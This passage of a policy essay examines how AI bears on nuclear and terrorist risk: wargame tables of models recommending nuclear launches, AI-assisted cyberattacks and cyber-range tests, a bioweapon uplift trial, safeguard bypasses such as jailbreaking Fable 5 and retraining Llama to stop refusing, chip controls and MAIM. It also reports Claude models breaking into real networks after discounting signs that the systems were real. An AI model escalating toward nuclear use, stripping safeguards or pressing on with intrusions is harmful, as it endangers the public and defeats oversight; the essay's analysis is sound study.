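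| Model | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

The high rates are partly a result of the prompt, which did not mention civilians and stated that the model's leaders expected to win. More surprisingly, Claude Sonnet's rate fell in Japanese from 93 to 17 per cent when the sides were even, and from 40 per cent to zero when its side was winning. Five of the models recommended launching in nearly every case, whatever the language. Touchent did not test Korean.

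Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between AI models show how the models behave, not how human leaders would. They suspect that models escalate because they were trained on books about threats and resolve, and on official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Strategists have written much less about accepting defeat. Their objection is a good reason not to predict wars from these studies, but a model trained on one-sided texts would still give bad advice.

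A reckless leader could also repeat a question until a model gave the desired answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts that Jensen and colleagues used, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asked ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A human adviser would notice the repetition and might resign or warn someone.

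### The Binance theft

Isolated governments already gain a great deal from hacking. On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The thieves spent the following days moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide its origin. American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

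AI played a small part in the Binance hack. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers relied mainly on patiently deceiving employees, as in earlier thefts.

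The sum is perhaps a fifth of what North Korea's economy produces in a year. It is about six times what Senate investigators thought Aum Shinrikyo was worth, and no terrorist group could expect to keep a team of hackers working for years under a government's protection. But it would pay for only about 13 days of the planned American missile defence, which would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. North Korea could use the money to buy more missiles and perhaps better computers, but not the means to disarm a great power.

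The theft also shows little about North Korea's ability to attack a nuclear command system. An exchange has to let customers move money over the internet, and the thieves succeeded as soon as they got some of it out. They did not have to block every route at once or stay undetected afterwards.

### Between terrorists and great powers

An unstable government with nuclear weapons poses a greater risk of nuclear war than a terrorist group does. Kim Jong Un can already order a nuclear strike without AI, while a terrorist group would have to steal a weapon or trick someone else into firing one. But his government is easier to deter than Aum Shinrikyo was, at least until it starts to collapse.

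An unstable government without nuclear weapons is more like a rich terrorist group, but it has more to fear if anyone traces an attack to it, because its location is known.

Neither an unstable government nor one run by a reckless leader is likely to disable another country's nuclear deterrent, and a small nuclear state is much more likely to be the target of such an attempt. If the United States or China built an AI system that could reliably find North Korea's launchers, Kim Jong Un would have a stronger reason to fire his missiles early, to let his officers fire them without his order, or to let a machine launch them. His government would become more dangerous even though it had gained no new ability.

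## What attackers have done with AI, and the doubt that terrorists can do much more

A terrorist group would need some new ability to cause destruction on a nuclear scale, and many specialists doubt that AI will provide it. Besides knowledge, an attacker needs practical skill, materials, money and a good deal of luck. So far, most attacks carried out with AI's help have been small or have relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

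### Three ways terrorists might destroy humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Even a nuclear bomb in New York would not cause either unless it set off something much larger. They describe three pathways to such an outcome, which need very different abilities.

In an "existential attack", terrorists would build a weapon that could kill nearly everyone, or manipulate states into using their own. A pathogen, for instance, would have to be deadly and contagious, and keep spreading despite quarantines and vaccines. Making one would take extraordinary scientific skill and a great deal of money. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the argument from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, compares such attacks to "the plots of movie supervillains".

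An "existential spoiler" sabotages an attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a cult that blows up a rocket meant to deflect an asteroid. A more likely target might be peace talks between two nuclear powers at war, which a nationalist group could wreck without wanting a nuclear war. A few explosives or guns might be enough for such an attack. But the attack causes a catastrophe only if one is already close and nobody has time to repair the rocket or restart the talks.

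"Systemic harm" is damage caused by the way governments respond to an ordinary terrorist attack. They might ban research that would have stopped a later pandemic, or spend so much on counterterrorism that they neglect worse dangers. They might also hurriedly remove an AI system's safeguards so that it can hunt the terrorists. Terrorists may need hardly any skill to cause this kind of harm, since a crude assassination could start a war between great powers, as one did in 1914.

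Pathways that need less skill depend more on circumstances that terrorists cannot arrange. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore think terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. They consider the expertise and resources needed for a direct attack "far beyond a typical (or even state-sponsored) terrorist organisation". They also admit that the evidence is poor, because nobody would survive a successful attack to study it, and past failures may not resemble an attempt that would succeed.

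Kallenborn and Ackerman's estimate is less reassuring about destruction on a nuclear scale than about extinction. An attack that killed ten million people would not end civilisation, but its death toll would be nearly 50 times the highest estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

### What AI progress since 2023 changes

In an August 2023 paper, Kallenborn and Ackerman named AI among the advances that might lower the barriers considerably. AI could help most with a direct attack, because skill is a large part of what terrorists lack for one. Many groups already have the skill for a spoiler or for systemic harm, and AI cannot create the natural threats, such as an approaching asteroid, that a spoiler might depend on.

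How much AI helps a group depends on what else the group lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 per cent chance of working out how to make a weapon, a 5 per cent chance of then mastering the laboratory work, and a 5 per cent chance of then getting the equipment and materials and using the weapon successfully. Its overall chance is 1 in 40,000. If AI raises the first figure to 50 per cent, the overall chance becomes 1 in 800, which is 50 times higher but still low. If AI also raises the chance of mastering the laboratory work to 25 per cent, the overall chance becomes 1 in 160. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a chatbot can teach practical skills as well as facts.

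Kallenborn and Ackerman also considered the risk of terrorists acquiring a superintelligent AI system. They put the immediate risk at zero because no such system existed, and thought the later risk would depend on whether building one took a huge data centre or only a laptop. Companies train the strongest models in huge data centres but rent them to the public over the internet, so a terrorist doesn't have to build one. The terrorist still has to get past the company's safeguards, unless an open-weight model is good enough.

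### Bombs and guns

Terrorists might simply use AI to get better at what they already do. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, makes this argument in *Overlooking the obvious*, published by Breaking Defense in September 2026. AI companies have hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Brobst thinks they have done far less about guns and ordinary explosives, which terrorists use to kill thousands of people every year. Many attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics, and a chatbot can help with both.

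Brobst's examples include two large organisations, Islamic State and the Nigerian group Boko Haram. Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools and trains some of them in person. It mostly uses AI for propaganda, but its members have also asked AI for help with bombs and remote-controlled vehicles. Brobst also cites a study that found Boko Haram using AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices. These examples are good evidence that terrorists want AI's help, but weaker evidence that it makes them more dangerous, because both groups had killed thousands of people before chatbots existed, and we can't tell from their questions whether the answers made any attack deadlier.

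The same doubt applies to the best-known case of a lone attacker. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said it was the first case they knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. But Livelsberger was a serving Special Forces soldier, and OpenAI said the model had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. He shot himself, and the explosion caused only minor injuries to other people. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. Federal investigators said an AI chat program had been used to research explosives.

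Brobst worries about such attackers becoming more competent. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by Brobst's count, while the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. In 2015, gunmen killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 130 in Paris. Brobst attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI could supply.

This is only partly convincing. As Brobst notes, the Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel, so the information was available to determined people long before AI. The Paris attackers also numbered about ten, and some had fought in Syria, while the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple. AI might have helped the couple plan better, but it could not have given them eight more people with rifles.

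The Oklahoma City bombing was tiny beside a nuclear explosion, but even a small attack can start a conflict between nuclear powers, as the one at Pahalgam did. If each such conflict had a 2 per cent chance of turning nuclear and AI doubled the number of conflicts from ten to 20, the chance of at least one nuclear war would rise from about 18 to 33 per cent. Making ordinary terrorism slightly more effective could therefore matter more to nuclear powers than greatly raising the odds of an engineered plague, as long as those odds remain tiny.

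### The trial of 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI can teach beginners practical laboratory skills comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial does not cause disease.

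The participants received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a chatbot. The researchers let 76 of them use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
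|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded, which counts against the expectation that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist. Amodei fears a model that coaches an unskilled person for weeks or months, and the trial came close to testing that directly. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest parts of the work, and a beginner could seldom tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

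But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Among people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and the group with AI finished about six days earlier. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

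A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. On the other hand, 40 per cent of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker would probably use AI better. The models tested are also now well over a year old. The trial is good evidence about what AI added for untrained people in 2025, but not about what it would add for a trained biologist or what a late-2026 model could do.

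Five of the beginners without AI, about one in 15, completed the core tasks in eight weeks with a well-stocked laboratory and a web browser. Completing those tasks is a long way from making a weapon, but laboratory skill may be a weaker barrier than the comparison between the two groups makes it seem.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has assessed its newer models against two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

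These judgements do not contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues counted what beginners finished, while Anthropic has to decide what a model might let someone do before anyone has tried. A company that cannot rule out serious help has good reason to assume the worst and add safeguards. Reaching the lower threshold therefore does not prove that a terrorist with Claude could make a weapon. Staying below the higher threshold is not very comforting either, because existing weapons could already kill a great many people.

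Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since crossing a threshold could mean more restrictions on its product. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. We would learn more about novices from repeating the trial with today's models, and with enough people to detect a doubling, than from the old trial or the company's assessments.

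### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Hacking needs no laboratory, so AI can help with a larger share of the work. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that such a rise might be coming. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

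The attackers took automated tools that security specialists had designed to test their clients' defences and combined them with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier.

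The FBI put more emphasis on who could now carry out an attack. Its November alert, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, described a tool that lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many organisations at once. Some intruders gained high-level access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept spreading.

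On 5 December the FBI issued another warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It said that AI-assisted campaigns had since at least October targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The title is less alarming than it sounds. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI did not name the attackers or the agencies they targeted.

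Together, the British and American accounts indicate that AI has given experienced hackers few new abilities but has given many other people some of the abilities those hackers already had. So far, the known users of these tools are criminals and groups working for states, and neither agency has blamed terrorists. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. If that is right, most of the new hackers will be after money. But a terrorist group that could never have recruited a good hacker can use the same tools.

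### Tests on simulated and real networks

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute give a better idea of the limits of what AI can do than criminals' attacks do, because a thief has no reason to attack a well-defended network when there are easier ones to rob. The institute builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", and has AI models attack them.

In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed a second test, on a simulated industrial control system. By May Claude Mythos Preview had completed both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

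The Institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50 in computing.

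The conditions were favourable because the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol had failed completely on the same range, so the jump from one generation to the next was large. This jump also supports Mowshowitz's worry about biology, because a model's consistent failure on a test may give little warning that its successor will always pass.

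AI models have also broken into real networks without anyone intending it. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases involving Claude. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

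These cases are weaker evidence of skill than the Zero Energy result, because the companies' defences had simple gaps. But they show that a serious intrusion can happen without hostile intent. If a government's AI agent strayed into a rival's military network during a crisis, the rival would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

### What separates a company's network from a nuclear force

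A thief can rob whichever organisations turn out to be vulnerable, but someone who wants to disable a nuclear deterrent has to break into a particular network. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into any one organisation. A thief who sends it against 10,000 organisations should expect to get into ten. An attacker with only one target still has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and trying again the next day helps very little if the target doesn't have a weakness the agent can exploit. Cheap, fast attacks therefore help thieves much more than attackers who need a particular network.

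The tests also skip the first step of an attack, getting into the network. The AI Security Institute said that the ranges it used earlier in 2026 start once the attacker has some access to the network, and that they have no active defenders. Nuclear states isolate the equipment that carries launch orders, so gaining any access could be harder than everything that comes afterwards. AI agents also depend on trial and error. They can try thousands of things against a website and learn from each failure, but they would learn very little about a network they could not reach, and on a closely watched network every failure might alert the defenders.

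In a commentary on Claude Mythos, RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, the advantage will go to whoever has what AI cannot easily supply, such as niche skills, insiders, and operations that combine hacking with physical equipment. Intelligence services have spent decades acquiring these, and a small group would probably have none. By this reasoning, better AI could leave terrorists further behind states in attacking the best-protected systems, even as it helps them attack ordinary companies.

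Silencing a nuclear force would require blocking every link in a system at once, and nothing in the FBI's or the NCSC's warnings describes an attempt to do that. The new abilities are more relevant to provoking a nuclear power than to disarming it. An attacker who wants to alarm a government can target power companies, telephone networks or ordinary military offices, which are much easier to reach than launch equipment. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Even accidental failures could be dangerous during a nuclear crisis. Skinner notes that in the weeks before the FBI's December warning, outages disrupted Microsoft services and systems at several American agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems, and could do so calmly because the United States was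 not in a nuclear crisis at the time.

AI can now break into a well-secured network on its own, which sceptics could reasonably deny until recently. It reached that point within eight months of the first success against a weak one. The isolation of launch systems, the number of separate links and a small group's lack of missiles are much stronger reasons for doubt, because they do not depend on AI being bad at hacking.

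## Keeping AI from small actors without handing too much power to states

Most measures that would keep powerful AI from terrorists would leave it with a few governments and companies. Spreading it widely would reduce their control over it, but would also make it available to groups like Aum Shinrikyo. In the earlier invented example, giving a million people access produced a 9.5 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophic attack. Limiting access to 10,000 people would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent. But the restriction would do more harm than good if it also raised the yearly chance of a government causing an equally bad catastrophe by more than 9.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure either effect, which is a reason to prefer controls that do not give governments much extra power.

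### Chips, model files and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips, companies would guard the files of their strongest models, and safeguards would stop customers from using those models to cause mass harm.

The paper proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer said. Unlike uranium, a chip can also calculate which country it is in by timing signals from several landmarks, and it could shut down if a smuggler took it across a border.

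Chips are harder to control than uranium in other respects. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but developers need a huge number of chips only when training a model. Anyone with the finished files can copy them for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips. Programmers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, while physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the requirement halves every year, it will take about 3,000 in five years. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while ordinary businesses want AI chips in enormous numbers.

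Smuggling is already common. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess.

Large-scale chip smuggling mostly serves companies and governments that want to build or run AI at that scale, while a terrorist group can rent a few chips by the hour. Chip tracking therefore restrains states more than small groups. It matters a great deal for a government like North Korea's, which would need a huge number of chips to train a leading model of its own.

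Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their model files from terrorists, and from employees who might publish the files on principle. They think it implausible that companies could keep the files from a superpower's spies. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would do the United States more harm than good. Great powers could still steal the models, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such states are far less likely than terrorists to make a biological weapon.

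Open-weight models don't have to be stolen, because their developers publish the files for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of a model's files once it has published them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The gap may be wider now, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in June 2026. If a gap of three to seven months also holds for hacking, anyone could download a model able to break into the Zero Energy test network by some time between March and July 2027.

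Safeguards work best when the model stays on its developer's computers, because the company can filter requests, check customers' identities and ban those who misuse the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to bypasses does not appear possible today. Someone who downloads a model can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research retrained Meta's Llama 3 70B in this way in 30 minutes on a single chip.

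In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, call safeguards "notoriously brittle" and note that the United States cannot control what other countries release. They conclude that keeping people from what AI can tell them "seems impossible at the moment".

Delaying small actors' access to a model is more realistic than preventing it, and a few months can be valuable if defenders get the model first. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to selected partners so that they could find and fix flaws. A browser company can fix a flaw and update its users' software within days, but a water company that hasn't updated its software in ten years will probably waste the time. A few months would also seldom be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

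Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international agreement not to publish the files of any model as good at virology as an expert. This is probably the best of their ideas for keeping AI from terrorists, because publication is the one step nobody can reverse and most users would lose very little from a ban. But the agreement would need China's support. They point out that the United States has worked with both the Soviet Union and China to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from others, because all three feared the same thing.

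### American control of model releases

The US government intervened more directly in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

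The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was available to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards and got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

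Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and the administration gave a different account. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised officials more early access to its models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI released the model widely only after the administration approved in July.

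The June order was badly aimed as a measure against terrorists because it covered foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American planning an attack would have kept access while a British hospital's security team lost it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

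The order was much more effective at showing companies that the government was in charge. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes power shifting from the technology companies to the government. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls the arrangement involuntary licensing in practice, as does *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

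The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with other governments. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But it warns that under secret rules, an administration could give a new model to the Republican Party before an election and withhold it from the Democrats.

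The legal basis for controlling AI model files is also weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is poorly suited to the task. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model files, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether such files count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

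Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set out in law. Published criteria and court review would make favouritism harder without giving terrorists much help. But they would not restrain the government's own use of AI. Officials would still see each model before the public did, and the military could use it to look for submarines.

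### The case for wide access

Some people oppose such controls. The American programmer George Hotz, for example, has long argued that AI is safer when many people have it than when a few do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" position whose supporters oppose compulsory testing and limits on chip exports, and want American companies to keep publishing their models' files. Supporters fear controls would concentrate power, and believe AI helps defenders more than attackers.

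The fear that controls on AI would concentrate power is reasonable. Amodei worries more about seizures of power than about terrorists, and the governments and companies he thinks might seize power are the ones that would enforce the controls. An open-weight model is also hard to take away. When Fable 5 became unavailable overnight in June, people who ran downloaded models were unaffected.

Wide access might even help preserve nuclear deterrence. Russia has no significant AI industry, but its engineers could use a downloaded Chinese model to design better decoys for their missile launchers. A terrorist group with the same model could not find and destroy the launchers. If disarming strikes were the only danger, there would be a good case for publishing almost everything.

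The claim about defenders is much weaker, because it depends on the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a technology should spread freely if it favours defenders. They consider this debatable if it favours attackers but can do only local harm, and would restrict it only if the harm could be catastrophic. A tool for finding flaws in web browsers might pass this test, but a tool for designing pathogens fails because an outbreak could spread before anyone had a vaccine, however many well-meaning people used the same model.

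Unfortunately, a general-purpose model may be good at both jobs, and its developer cannot publish only half of it. Developers might instead leave dangerous knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model then resisted extensive efforts to teach it the missing knowledge, though it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. If this works for the strongest models, companies could publish them with less risk and governments would have less reason to license them. Doing the same for hacking would be difficult, because a model that writes good software inevitably learns a lot about software flaws.

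### Mutual sabotage of AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to stop a great power from seeking a strategic monopoly. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival building AI to dominate everyone else would disable the project before it succeeded. It might start by spying, then have an insider quietly sabotage the training, then attack the power supply or cooling systems. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

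The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still sabotage it during construction.

The main difficulty with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is knowing when to attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake once warheads have exploded. Under MAIM, it must act on intelligence about what a rival's software might soon be able to do. From a satellite, a data centre that trains a shopping assistant looks much like one that designs weapons, and the same data centre may do both.

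Generous and colleagues note that nobody knows where states' red lines are. A lead of several months in AI might bring a massive advantage, which could tempt a rival to strike, but it is unclear how the victim would respond or whether AI scientists would be lawful targets in a war. The victim might well have nuclear weapons, which China did not when the United States considered attacking it in the early 1960s.

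Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make MAIM safer. Governments could agree in advance on how serious each kind of sabotage is, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a project is harmless. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules, without revealing its secrets. Inspection seems more useful than the threat of sabotage, because it could show a frightened government that it has no reason to attack.

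Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would restrain great powers and the large companies within their borders, but not a lone attacker with a downloaded model, who has no data centre to sabotage. It would hardly be mutual against a small state, since the United States could wreck a North Korean AI project much more easily than North Korea could wreck an American one.

### Hardware guarantees

The chips themselves might provide a less violent check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second, secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could confirm what the chip had computed without revealing the details, or block computations that broke agreed rules. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no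 government could quickly abandon them.

The United States and China would each suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own secure processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000.

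With such chips, a state could try to guarantee that its AI would not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Governments can already write treaties about weapons they foresee, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. But AI might discover a way to track submarines that nobody had thought to ban. To detect that, a verifier would have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring might become less far-fetched if AI on monitored chips did most of the research, but admit that it would be very challenging and could be quite intrusive. The rule would also be hard to write, because a sensor that tracks whales or icebergs may track submarines too.

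A weaker state might reject this guarantee even if it could verify it. By the time AI produced an unforeseen weapon, the state might be too far behind in technology and wealth to bargain. It would probably prefer to limit its rival's AI from the start, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model. Another option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc's chips need regular permission from the other bloc to keep working. A frightened government could then switch off its rival's chips instead of bombing them. But it could also switch them off over a trade dispute, which might shut down the rival's banks and hospitals. The leading state has little reason to accept that risk while it expects to win the race.

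These chips would do less to stop small actors. Aarne and Petrie explain that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, because the same search for software flaws can help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them. A chip could stop working outside an approved location or after its licence expired, which would make it much less useful to a smuggler. But someone could still run a small model on a gaming computer, since the scheme would probably exempt consumer hardware.

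The proposal's great advantage is that it could bind the strongest governments, which most of the other controls do not restrict. It will not do so soon, because the participating states would have to agree on a design, oversee the factories, and replace or register the powerful chips already in use. They would also have to allow the new devices into their secret military data centres, where a search for enemy submarines would most likely take place.

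### Human control of launch decisions

Governments need no new hardware to promise that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France made that promise jointly in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. But the nuclear states have not settled what human control requires or how to check that anyone keeps the promise.

Even an unverified promise gives officers and officials a reason to object if a leader wants to automate a launch, and it keeps people in place who might notice a false alarm. A terrorist group that wanted to start a war would have to fool those people as well as the sensors. The promise would be more useful if it also covered the officers who carry out a launch order.

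Human control does not prevent a deliberate first strike. An American president could make every nuclear decision personally and still use AI to find every Chinese launcher. A promise to keep humans in control also would not restrain North Korea, whose law already provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attacks its command system.

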